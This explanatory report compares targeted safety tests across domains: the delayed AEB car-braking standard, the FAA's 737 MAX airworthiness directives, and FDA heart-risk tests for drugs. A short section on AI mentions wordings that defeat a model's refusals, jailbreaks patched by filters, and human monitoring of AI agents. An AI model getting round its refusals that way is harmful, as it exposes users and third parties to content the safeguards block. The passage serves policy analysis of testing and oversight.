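stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

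A speed of 62 mph is 90.9 feet per second, and 1 g is 32.2 feet per second per second, so the distance is:

90.9 × 0.2 + 90.9² ÷ (2 × 32.2) = about 146 feet

Now suppose a car traveling at 74 mph, or 108.5 feet per second, begins braking at the same point. It covers about 22 feet during the delay, which leaves 124 feet for braking:

impact speed² = 108.5² − (2 × 32.2 × 124)

The car hits the stopped vehicle at about 61 feet per second, or 42 mph. The NTSB's figure is about 39 mph. The agency may have allowed for some slowing during the 0.2 seconds, because braking force that builds steadily over that time gives about 38 mph. Either way, the benefit would be large. The NTSB cites a study of US crashes in which the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph.

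But the standard does not require a car at 74 mph to start braking 146 feet away. Above 62 mph, AEB only has to come on before the impact, and the NTSB calls the likely benefit speculative. The example is also optimistic if the driver does not brake, because in that case FMVSS 127 requires the car to stop without contact only from speeds up to 50 mph. The same formula gives a stopping distance of 98 feet from 50 mph. A car that started braking at that distance at 74 mph would still hit the stopped vehicle at about 56 mph.

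The case for the standard is stronger for the Philadelphia crash, in which the Ford was speeding. The NTSB concluded that if the driver had kept to the 45 mph limit, a car built to FMVSS 127 would have been required to avoid the collision, which would have prevented both deaths. However, the crash happened at 3:16 a.m., and the corresponding track test is run in daylight.

### What carmakers objected to

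Carmakers generally supported AEB but opposed the no-contact rule. They wanted the standard to allow light collisions, at up to about 6 mph, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA (2024) refused both requests that November.

The dispute is partly about how much variation a test should allow. A car that avoids the target in 98 percent of runs has a 64 percent chance of hitting it at least once in fifty runs, and the standard does not limit how many runs NHTSA may do. A maker that wants to avoid a failed test must therefore design the car to do better than the standard requires. Carmakers argued that the no-contact rule would lead to more false braking. NHTSA replied that controlling variation between cars is the maker's job under every safety standard.

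The two sides also disagreed about whether the technology was ready. In 2023 NHTSA tested six vehicles, and one, priced below the market average, was able to meet the requirements. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, pointed out that even this car had not avoided contact on every run of the hardest test. NHTSA answered that the law lets it set standards that force makers to develop new technology, and that a standard can be practicable even if no existing car meets every part of it. It also cited rapid progress in the 43 mph IIHS test, where the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10 percent to 56 percent between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

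One car out of six is weak evidence that the whole industry can comply. However, the standard allowed five years, and the IIHS results suggest that carmakers improve quickly when someone publishes a harder test. Those results do not show how the same cars would perform at 50 or 62 mph.

The trade group sued in January 2025. Three days later, the Trump administration took office and told agencies to review recent rules. The court put the case on hold while the government reconsidered the standard, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown recount in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). In March 2026 the government told the court it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years.

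### The proposed delay to 2031

NHTSA announced that proposal on November 24, 2026, in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. Large carmakers would then have until September 1, 2031, to comply, and small ones would have a year longer. The no-contact requirement would stay for now, although NHTSA is asking for evidence on whether it is practicable.

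The agency's main reason is that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary NCAP tests. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." NHTSA is also asking for data on how often AEB brakes for no reason and how dangerous unexpected braking is.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes consumer groups, police organizations and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary. Its president, Cathy Chase, argues that carmakers already had more than five years and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. She also finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

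The 90 percent figure does not show how many cars could pass the test, because a system can count as AEB without being able to stop a car from 50 mph. NHTSA's evidence is also hard to assess, because its announcement does not give pass rates or identify which tests the cars failed. The problems in low light probably involve pedestrians, since the standard has no test in the dark with a vehicle ahead. If so, they are a weak reason to postpone the stopped-vehicle test. NHTSA could introduce that test on the original date and allow more time for the pedestrian tests at night. Based on the agency's 2024 estimate, delaying the whole standard by two years would lead to about 720 additional deaths, or fewer if many manufacturers comply early.

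### Thirteen years from crash to deadline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | A Tesla hits a fire truck in Culver City, the first crash on NHTSA's list |
| August 2021 | NHTSA opens the Tesla investigation |
| November 2021 | Congress orders an AEB standard |
| June 2023 | NHTSA proposes FMVSS 127 |
| May 2024 | NHTSA adopts it |
| November 2026 | NHTSA proposes a two-year delay |
| September 2029 | Current deadline for large carmakers |
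| September 2031 | Proposed deadline |

If the delay goes through, new cars won't have to pass the test until thirteen years and eight months after the first listed crash. Writing the standard took only two and a half of those years, counting from the order by Congress. More than seven would be lead time for carmakers to redesign their vehicles. NHTSA first proposed three to four years for large carmakers, some of which asked for up to eight.

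Two and a half years is quick for NHTSA. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 it had issued six, all late. A wider count by NHTSA (2024) covers 57 rulemaking orders in three transportation laws. The agency had completed 38 of them by December 2024, including 17 of 21 from the 2012 law but only 4 of 11 from the 2021 law.

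Some of the delay comes from the procedure. NHTSA has to research a test, publish a proposal, consider public comments and sometimes consult again before it can adopt a rule. The AEB proposal drew more than a thousand comments. Poor planning has also contributed. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NHTSA consistently followed good scheduling practice only when reviewing draft rules, not during the earlier research and drafting. The agency also has fewer staff now, with a reported 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024.

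Other rules from the same period have moved more slowly than FMVSS 127. Congress wanted a standard by November 2024 for impaired-driver detection, which might have helped in Philadelphia. NHTSA has so far published only a preliminary request for comments, which drew more than 18,000 responses, and the NTSB found no date for a proposal. An AEB requirement for heavy trucks was still at the proposal stage in July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026).

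A recall can be much faster than a new safety standard. Tesla filed the Autopilot recall 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation, and the recall covered cars already on the road. FMVSS 127 doesn't require cars built before its deadline to pass its tests.

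## How do airworthiness directives deal with a defect that is likely to recur?

An airworthiness directive applies to aircraft already in service, and the FAA can issue one within days. FMVSS 127, by comparison, took two and a half years to write and will cover only new cars. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to change their flight manuals. But a second MAX crashed in March 2019, and the FAA did not order a permanent repair until November 2020.

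### The legal test

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when a product is unsafe and others built to the same *type design* (the design the FAA approved) are likely to have the same problem or develop it later. Suppose a mechanic finds a crack in a wing fitting. If a botched repair caused it, other aircraft are probably safe, and the FAA can deal with that one aircraft by other means. If the shape of the fitting caused it, the same crack may be forming in other aircraft of the same design.

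The rules set no minimum number of accidents, and one can be enough if engineers understand the cause. The FAA acted on the MAX after one crash and an analysis by Boeing, whereas NHTSA had identified eleven crashes when it opened the Tesla investigation.

A directive applies to an aircraft even if the operator has altered the affected part. If the directive conflicts with the maker's service instructions, operators must follow the directive. They can often still fly the aircraft to a repair base, though the FAA can attach conditions or refuse.

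A maker's assurance that every aircraft has already been modified to comply is not a reason to skip a directive. Without a directive, according to a draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, the unsafe design would remain approved and nothing would guarantee that the modification stayed on the aircraft. FAA staff also may not withdraw a directive merely because every operator has complied with it.

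### From report to repair

The process often starts with a report from the manufacturer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires manufacturers to report certain failures, such as the loss of more than one hydraulic system during a flight, unless they determine that improper maintenance or use caused the failure. A design fault that makes such mistakes more likely, like the one NHTSA found in Autopilot, could therefore go unreported.

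For large passenger aircraft, FAA staff then estimate the danger with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The agency uses the results to decide whether a condition is unsafe and to choose a remedy, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

The urgency of the danger determines which kind of rule the FAA can use.

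| Type of directive | When the FAA uses it | When the public can comment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, then final rule | The remedy can wait for consultation | Before adoption |
| Immediately adopted rule | Consultation would take too long, but the remedy can wait for publication | After adoption |
| Emergency directive | The remedy cannot wait even for publication | After the FAA publishes it |

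Most directives begin as proposals. An emergency directive binds only the people who receive it directly, so the FAA has to publish the same text, normally within 30 days, to bind everyone else.

A directive can require inspections, repairs, limits on how operators use the aircraft, or a combination of these. For the cracked fitting, the FAA might require airlines to inspect it every 500 flights until they install a stronger one.

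The inspections would be an *interim action*, and installing the new fitting would be a *terminating action*, which ends the need for inspections. The FAA generally has to justify skipping public comment for each action separately. If airlines must start inspecting this week but have two years to replace the fitting, the agency can order the inspections at once but has to seek public comment before requiring the replacement. When the final remedy is ready, a new directive supersedes the old one.

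Operators can also propose another way to deal with the hazard, known as an *alternative method of compliance*. They may use it only if an FAA manager agrees that it provides an acceptable level of safety. The FAA's *Alternative Methods of Compliance (AMOC)* (2026) updated the instructions to staff on such requests.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

The 737 MAX has a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the *angle of attack* (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) is very high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then has to pull harder to raise the nose further, as FAA handling rules require. MCAS should never activate in normal flight.

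The original version of MCAS could act on a false reading from a single sensor. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off with a sensor error of 21 degrees. MCAS activated more than twenty times as the pilots tried to counteract it, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Two years earlier, in June 2016, a Boeing employee had asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and an engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The report also describes a presentation to the FAA after the crash, in which Boeing acknowledged that it had identified the danger of false data from one sensor but, relying on engineering judgment, had not analyzed it in its assessment of possible failures. Boeing had completed that assessment before changing MCAS during flight testing and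 did not repeat it afterward. It had also assumed that repeated activation was no worse than a single one.

Boeing maintained that none of this broke FAA rules, and the agency's own review in early 2019 found no violations. The MAX had therefore gone through prior approval without anyone fully analyzing the failure that caused the crash. Insurance Journal (2020), citing an inspector general's findings, reported that the FAA had delegated final approval of MCAS to Boeing and that FAA certification engineers reviewed the system in detail only after the accident.

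### A three-day fix

On November 7, 2018, the FAA sent owners and operators of the MAX an emergency directive giving them three days to revise the flight manual (FAA, 2018). Under the revision, crews had to follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the stabilizer moved without a command and they saw one of several other signs, such as disagreement between the airspeed displays. That procedure included switching off the electric system that moves the stabilizer.

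The published version, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), estimated that 45 US aircraft needed the change, which would take one hour's work and cost $85 per aircraft. The agency described the directive as an interim action and said it "might consider further rulemaking" if it later identified a final action. The head of the FAA later told Congress that the agency had already concluded, when it issued the emergency directive, that the permanent remedy would have to be a design change.

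Neither the directive nor the bulletin that Boeing issued the day before mentioned MCAS by name. Boeing's bulletin listed the warnings that a false sensor reading could trigger, but did not explain that many could come at once and confuse the crew. The NTSB later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds, without accounting for all these alerts. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared that result with the FAA.

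### A forecast of fifteen more crashes

In December 2018, FAA staff used TARAM to estimate the remaining risk. They projected that, even with the new manual procedures, the flaw in MCAS would cause 15.4 crashes and kill 2,921 people if it wasn't fixed, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The forecast covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, or roughly one crash every two years.

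The forecast assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected crashes = false activations × share of crews that fail to respond

Dividing 15.4 crashes by 0.01, the share of crews assumed not to respond, gives about 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet. If one crew in ten failed to respond, the same number of activations would cause 154 crashes.

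The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. Agency staff expected a fix by July 2019, and Boeing was aiming for April 12. On March 10, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing everyone on board.

A rough calculation helps to explain why the wait might have seemed acceptable. About 310 MAX aircraft were in service, on average, during the four months between the emergency directive and the second crash. If the forecast's 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, the chance of a crash in those four months was about 1 percent. But if half of crews would have failed to respond, the chance was more than 40 percent. The FAA had little evidence for the share of crews that would fail to respond, and its decision depended heavily on that number.

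Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the reliance on crews by telling the House committee's staff in an interview that "pilots are part of the system". That is true of every airliner, but it does not show that pilots could handle this failure. The independent review of TARAM later criticized the method for using subjective judgments in place of data.

### What a targeted test in 2018 could have shown

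After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could have ordered a targeted test of the software, the sensors or the crews.

Engineers could have tested the software on the ground by sending a flight control computer a false high reading from one sensor and watching whether the computer kept commanding the nose down. By November 2018 this test would have added little, because Boeing's analysis had already shown that the computer could do this. It would have been far more useful in 2016, for checking the engineer's claim that MCAS would shut down.

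Testing the sensors on every aircraft might have found others that were badly calibrated, though an installation test had missed the error in Lion Air's sensor. A sensor can also work on the ground and fail an hour later, so passing the test would not have shown that an aircraft was safe to fly.

A test of crews would have been the most valuable, because the emergency directive relied on them. The FAA could have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, given them the new procedure, and triggered a false activation along with all the other alarms. If one crew in four could not cope, a test of ten crews would have had a 94 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. If the FAA's assumption was right and only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of two or more failures among ten crews was 0.4 percent, so two failures would have been strong evidence that the assumption was wrong.

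But ten successes would not have proved the assumption right. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than one crew in 100 would fail, the FAA would have needed about 300 crews in a row to succeed. Pilots who know they are being tested may also react faster than pilots on a routine flight, particularly after a widely reported crash.

A poor result on this kind of test would have given the FAA a strong reason to ground the MAX before the second crash. The test could not have predicted when the next sensor would fail, and it would not have found the separate wiring problem that the FAA later ordered airlines to correct.

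### What the final directive required

The FAA used a separate emergency order to ground the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. It worked with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent panels and identified seven safety issues that played a role in the two accidents, according to FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). In August 2020, the FAA proposed a new directive to replace the interim one (FAA, 2020).

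The final version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), took effect that November. It required operators to complete six main tasks before an aircraft could carry passengers again.

| Required action | Purpose | Estimated cost per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Install new flight control software | Prevent one faulty sensor from repeatedly pushing the nose down | $85 |
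| Revise the flight manual | Help crews recognize and respond to the failure | $85 |
| Install new display software | Warn crews when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree | $85 |
| Change the stabilizer wiring | Separate certain wires | Up to $10,505 |
| Test the angle-of-attack sensor system | Check the sensors on each aircraft | $850 |
| Make an operational readiness flight | Check each aircraft before it returns to service | No estimate |

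The listed costs come to at most $11,610 per aircraft. They cover labor and parts but not the cost of designing the software or grounding the fleet for twenty months.

The new software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew if the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It also allows only one activation each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so a pilot can always control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone. This keeps the movement from becoming as dangerous as it could under the 2018 directive, which relied on crews to stop it quickly.

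The sensor test and readiness flight were targeted tests of individual aircraft. They could find a loose connection or a badly fitted sensor, but not a mistake in the design shared by every aircraft. After Boeing changed the software to use two flight control computers at the same time, the FAA checked the design by testing how the software responded to various failures.

In September 2020, the agency also tested the new procedures with regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union, using airline pilots with different levels of experience. The regulators concluded that MAX pilots needed special training, including time in a full flight simulator. Boeing had designed the MAX to avoid a simulator requirement and changed its position only in January 2020.

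Some of the simulator evidence is open to question. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the agency's tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A maker with a large financial interest in the result should not be able to coach the pilots in a targeted test or choose its conditions. Foreign regulators' involvement provided some protection, though they still depended on Boeing for much of what they knew about the aircraft.

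### One design at a time

The 2020 directive covered only MAX aircraft that had received their airworthiness certificates by the time of the grounding. Boeing had to make the same changes to aircraft certified later before they could receive their certificates, so new aircraft could not leave the factory with the old fault.

A directive does not extend to other designs with a similar weakness. The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposed directive for the 737 MAX. Some, including those from the families of people killed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, asked the agency to review other models and future aircraft. The British Airline Pilots Association made 13 requests for changes in regulation and oversight that would apply to future models. The FAA answered that it was applying the lessons of the MAX elsewhere, but that these requests were outside the scope of a directive about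 one unsafe condition. Anyone who wanted a change to the general rules could petition for one.

If a fault is in an appliance itself, the FAA can issue a directive against that appliance wherever it is installed. The directive has to cover the aircraft instead if the fault arises from how the appliance works in a particular aircraft. A faulty sensor sold to several manufacturers might therefore need only one directive, but if manufacturers habitually designed software that relies on a single sensor, a general rule would be needed.

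The same is true of physical hazards that many designs share, such as metal fatigue or flammable vapor in fuel tanks. The FAA can order an inspection of one wing fitting because it knows where that fitting cracks. To make every manufacturer look for cracks in its own designs, the agency needs a rule that describes the hazard more broadly and leaves each company to work out where it might occur. Such a rule covers designs that have not yet failed, but it takes longer to write and is less precise about what to test.

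### What carries over to software and AI

Directives fit software well in one respect, because a fault in one copy of an AI model exists in every copy. Aircraft of the same design age differently, so a crack in one may never appear in another. If a regulator had shown that a certain wording defeated a model's refusals, it could issue a single order against the model without waiting for the same failure in each product built on it, much as the FAA can for an appliance used in several aircraft designs.

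Updated models are harder to deal with because a later version may have lost the fault or may have it in a slightly different form. The MAX directive named the exact software version that operators had to install, and allowed later versions only if the FAA had approved them as replacements. Most AI models need no such approval. A regulator could instead require the developer to repeat the targeted test on every new version, which would follow the FAA's principle that a past repair doesn't guarantee that an aircraft will stay repaired.

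Separating interim from final action is useful for AI too. A developer might block a known jailbreak with a filter within days, then spend months training the model to refuse such requests. The MAX case shows that the interim measure needs its own test, especially when it relies on people. Telling staff to watch an AI agent closely and stop it if it misbehaves has the same weakness as the 2018 directive. Someone has to check whether ordinary users notice the problem and respond in time.

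A regulator could also follow aviation's approach to alternative methods by setting the result a developer has to achieve and letting it choose between adding a filter, training the model further and removing a feature. Developers usually know more than the government about repairing their own models, but an outside body would still need to confirm that the repair worked.

It is harder to be as confident in a fix for an AI model as the FAA was in its final remedy for the MAX. Engineers could trace the MAX failure from a sensor to a computer to the stabilizer, and change the design so that a bad reading no longer caused repeated nose-down commands. They could also list other ways the system might fail and analyze each one. Evaluators of an AI model can often show that a failure occurs but can't trace its cause. They have to rely on repeated trials, and a model that refuses 300 harmful requests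 in one style may still answer the next one, or answer a request that is worded differently.

Aviation and AI also differ in enforcement. The FAA could ground every US-registered MAX because aircraft need its permission to fly. An AI regulator without a comparable power could order a test and publish the result, but could not stop people from using a model that failed. Even with that power, its ability to do so would depend on how the developer had released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, faster than airlines can update their aircraft. If the company has let people download the model, they can keep using the old version, and there is no register of owners like the one that helped the FAA send out its emergency directive.

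## What happened when tests for a known hazard were introduced for drugs and car bodies?

Carmakers will not have to meet FMVSS 127 until 2029 at the earliest, so nobody can yet say whether its tests save lives. Three other targeted tests have a longer record. They check whether drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, whether diabetes drugs cause heart attacks, and whether a car's cabin gives way when a front corner hits something.

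The car test belongs to a rating program, and no law requires a carmaker to do well in it. The drug tests came from guidance, which is formally only a recommendation in the United States. But a company cannot sell a new drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so it has a strong reason to follow the agency's guidance.

### Drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm

In 1989, doctors reported that a patient taking the allergy drug terfenadine had developed *torsades de pointes*, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm. Heart drugs were already known to cause it, but according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, the case alerted doctors that apparently harmless drugs for other conditions could too.

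Terfenadine was most dangerous when it built up in the blood because of an overdose, liver disease or a second drug that stopped the body from breaking it down. *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* reports that the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw terfenadine once a safer alternative was available. Johnson & Johnson withdrew a similar drug, astemizole, about a year later. *Iatrogenic QT Abnormalities and Fatal Arrhythmias* reports that deaths from abnormal heart rhythms also led to the withdrawal or restriction of an antibiotic, a digestive drug and an antipsychotic.

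Ordinary drug trials are too small to find this problem. If a drug causes torsades in one patient in 20,000, a trial of 5,000 people has only a 22 percent chance of including a case. Researchers therefore look for a warning sign, a lengthened *QT interval*. This interval runs from the start of the Q wave to the end of the T wave on a heart trace, and shows roughly how long the lower chambers of the heart take to contract and reset electrically. Every drug known to cause torsades lengthens it, according to *False Negative ECG Device Results May Increase the Risk of Adverse Events*, although many drugs that lengthen it never cause torsades.

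In May 2005, regulators from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed with drug companies on E14, a guideline from ICH, the international body that harmonizes drug testing rules. The guideline, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), recommends a *thorough QT study* for most new drugs that reach the bloodstream.

In this study, healthy volunteers take the new drug, usually including a dose well above the normal one, to reproduce the high levels that build up in some patients. For comparison, they take a placebo and a drug with a small, known effect on the QT interval, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the researchers can't detect moxifloxacin's effect, they can't trust a finding that the new drug has none. They correct each measurement for heart rate, because the interval shortens as the heart speeds up.

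A drug gets a negative result, meaning no effect of concern, only if the study can rule out an average increase of 10 milliseconds. In simplified form, the researchers calculate:

upper limit = average increase + 1.645 × standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the average is. If a drug lengthens the interval by an average of 6 milliseconds with a standard error of 2, the upper limit is 9.3 and the result is negative. With the same average and a standard error of 3, the upper limit is 10.9 and the result is positive, so a company can't get a good result by running a small, imprecise study. ICH chose the 10-millisecond threshold to give reasonable assurance that the true effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds, a level at which drugs do not appear to cause torsades.

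After a positive result, the company must normally monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials. The result does not prove that the drug is dangerous or prevent its approval, so the guideline works more like a duty to test than a duty to pass. However, companies sometimes abandon a drug after a positive result.

#### What the studies caught

*The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* (Valentin, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses a database of 150 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 2006 and 2012. Forty-three had a positive result in a thorough QT study or its equivalent. Laboratory and animal tests had given no warning for 28 of these, including three that lengthened the QT interval by at least 20 milliseconds. But the database had results from all three kinds of laboratory and animal test for only nine of the 28, so more complete testing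 might have caught some of them earlier.

Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, counted 424 reports of QT studies that the FDA reviewed between 2016 and August 2024. Seventy involved drugs that lengthened the QT interval.

Nobody knows how many of the flagged drugs were harmless. A drug can lengthen the QT interval by blocking the hERG channel in heart cells while its effects on other channels keep the heart's rhythm stable. To prove such a drug safe, a company would have to give it to a very large number of patients, and if the company abandons the drug, nobody finds out whether it was safe. The FDA acknowledges in *Finding a Better Test for Predicting the Risk Drugs Pose* that it probably still treats some safe drugs as risky.

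The FDA also reports that no new drug has left the US market because of arrhythmia risk since the test became mandatory. That is a marked improvement on the 1990s and early 2000s, when several drugs were withdrawn for that reason. But the number of withdrawals does not measure deaths, since drugs that lengthen the QT interval can stay on sale with a warning.

The test may not be the only cause, either. Regulators had published a first document on the problem in 1997, and drug companies have become better at avoiding molecules that block hERG. Some of that improvement may be due to E14, because a company that expects a thorough QT study has good reason to screen out risky molecules first. It is not possible to tell from the record how much companies would have improved without E14.

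#### What they cost and how regulators loosened the rule

The FDA estimates that companies have spent more than $1 billion on about 450 thorough QT studies, a little over $2 million each. The monitoring that follows a positive result can cost more than the study. In *The cost-effectiveness of drug regulation*, Bouvy, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2012) modeled an antipsychotic that lengthens the QT interval and found that E14 would cost €2.4 million for each sudden cardiac death it prevented. Most of that was the cost of electrocardiograms for patients taking the drug.

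They concluded that the rule was poor value because it cost €187,000 for each additional year of life in full health, and no change they made to their assumptions reversed the result. The rule looks much better by the US Department of Transportation's standard of $11.6 million per life. The model also starts with a drug that reaches the market, so it probably leaves out the benefit of a company dropping a dangerous drug early.

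Regulators have since made the test cheaper. The original analysis compared the drug with the placebo at each time point and took the largest difference, so a few odd readings at one time point could decide the result. In December 2015, ICH endorsed a different main analysis, which fits a single model to all the measurements of blood concentration and QT interval change. Because every measurement contributes to the same estimate, researchers need fewer volunteers. Ji and colleagues found that the median study size fell by 35 to 67 percent, depending on the study design.

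The new analysis also lets companies take the measurements during early trials that they have to run anyway. If a trial reaches at least twice the highest drug concentration expected in patients, it does not need moxifloxacin for comparison. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, estimated that using early trials this way could save more than 80 percent of the cost of a separate study. Thorough QT studies fell from 75 percent of the reports the FDA reviewed in 2016 to 41 percent in 2023.

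Since 2022, drug companies have been able to test a lower dose in people if their laboratory and animal results are strong. For nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid, the company measured the QT interval in ten healthy volunteers, at 1.5 times the highest expected concentration. The remaining evidence came from tests on the hERG channel and in monkeys.

The cheaper method can also give wrong predictions. With macimorelin, another drug the FDA reviewed, the QT interval rose later than the drug's concentration in the blood, for unknown reasons. A model based only on the thorough QT study, which used a single high dose, could have predicted a smaller effect at lower doses. But an earlier trial had measured those doses and found the same pattern as at the high dose. Throughout these changes, regulators have kept the 10-millisecond limit and mainly loosened how a company may show that its drug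 meets it.

### Diabetes drugs and heart attacks

A company could win approval for a diabetes drug by showing that it lowered blood sugar, which doctors expected to prevent complications. In 2007, a pooled analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 percent. Heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, so such a drug could do more harm than good.

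There had been other warnings, which FDA (2018) summarized for a panel of outside advisers. In trials of muraglitazar, 1.47 percent of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67 percent of other patients. In another trial, published in 2008, 257 patients died under intensive treatment to lower blood sugar, compared with 203 under standard treatment.

In December 2008, the FDA advised companies to show that each new drug for type 2 diabetes did not raise heart risk too much, even if the drug's own trials had given no cause for concern. The agency's test compares the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease with and without the drug, using a ratio usually reported as a *hazard ratio*. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.3 means a rate 30 percent higher. The test looks at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, the range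 of ratios reasonably consistent with the data.

| Upper end of the range before approval | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | Gather more evidence before applying |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Usually run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Usually nothing more |

The limits determine how large a trial has to be. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths needed to give a harmless drug a 90 percent chance of meeting the limit is roughly:

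events needed = 42 ÷ (natural logarithm of the limit)²

This gives 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. The company testing semaglutide before approval planned for at least 122. Earlier drug programs had far fewer events when the FDA reviewed them, with 40 for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. The later heart trials of these drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events, respectively.

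Collecting so many events takes thousands of patients and several years. The saxagliptin trial enrolled 16,492 people. The liraglutide trial enrolled 9,340 people in 32 countries, began in 2010 and reported in 2016, according to *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions*. Trials on this scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which companies might otherwise spend developing other drugs. Even so, the FDA approved thirteen new non-insulin diabetes drugs in the decade after the guidance.

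#### No excess risk, and some surprises

By October 2018, companies had completed eight of these trials, and none had found an increased risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The FDA's review found that even rosiglitazone neither raised nor lowered heart risk, according to AJMC's *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials Now a Mainstay of ADA Sessions*. The agency had required costly testing of a whole class of products partly because of a failure that later evidence did not confirm.

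It is therefore hard to say whether the target harm fell. The new drugs may have been safe all along, or the guidance may have discouraged companies from developing riskier ones. Heart attack rates among people with diabetes can't settle the question, because other treatments affect them too. *Cardiovascular and mortality events in type 2 diabetes cardiovascular outcomes trials* describes one trial with strikingly few heart attacks and strokes, which the trial's investigators thought might be due to widespread use of statins, blood-pressure drugs and anti-clotting drugs.

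The trials' most valuable results went beyond what the guidance required. Liraglutide and semaglutide reduced the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, while empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths in particular. Canagliflozin also benefited the kidneys. According to the *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*, results like these led American and European diabetes associations to refine their treatment advice in 2018.

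There were also unexpected harms. More patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, and more patients on canagliflozin had amputations. The FDA could not tell whether the drugs or the way the trials were run caused these differences.

These discoveries probably came more from the size and length of the trials than from the hazard they targeted. A general safety trial that followed 10,000 high-risk patients for several years might have found the same things. But before the guidance, companies usually relied on shorter trials with healthier patients, so the targeted requirement produced general evidence that nobody had been collecting.

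#### Why the FDA withdrew the requirement

In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisers whether makers of every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even without a warning sign. The advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement, and members on both sides wanted changes, according to AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials but Many See Changes*.

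The alternative was to require a heart trial only when earlier data gave cause for concern. This approach could catch large risks but miss smaller ones. The five pre-approval trials of muraglitazar included only 44 deaths, heart attacks and strokes. That was enough to reveal a doubling of risk, but a 30 percent increase would probably have gone unnoticed.

The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) cited the trial results, including the benefits. The agency's draft replacement dropped the uniform limits on heart risk and proposed broader safety data, with more patients who are older or have chronic kidney disease (FDA, 2020). Companies may still choose to run large heart trials, because a good result can set a drug apart from its competitors.

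### Cars that hit something with one corner

By 2012, nearly every new car did well in IIHS's older frontal test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier. But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars were *small overlap* crashes, in which only a front corner hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole. The impact often misses the strong beams at the front of the car, so the cabin has to withstand most of the force.

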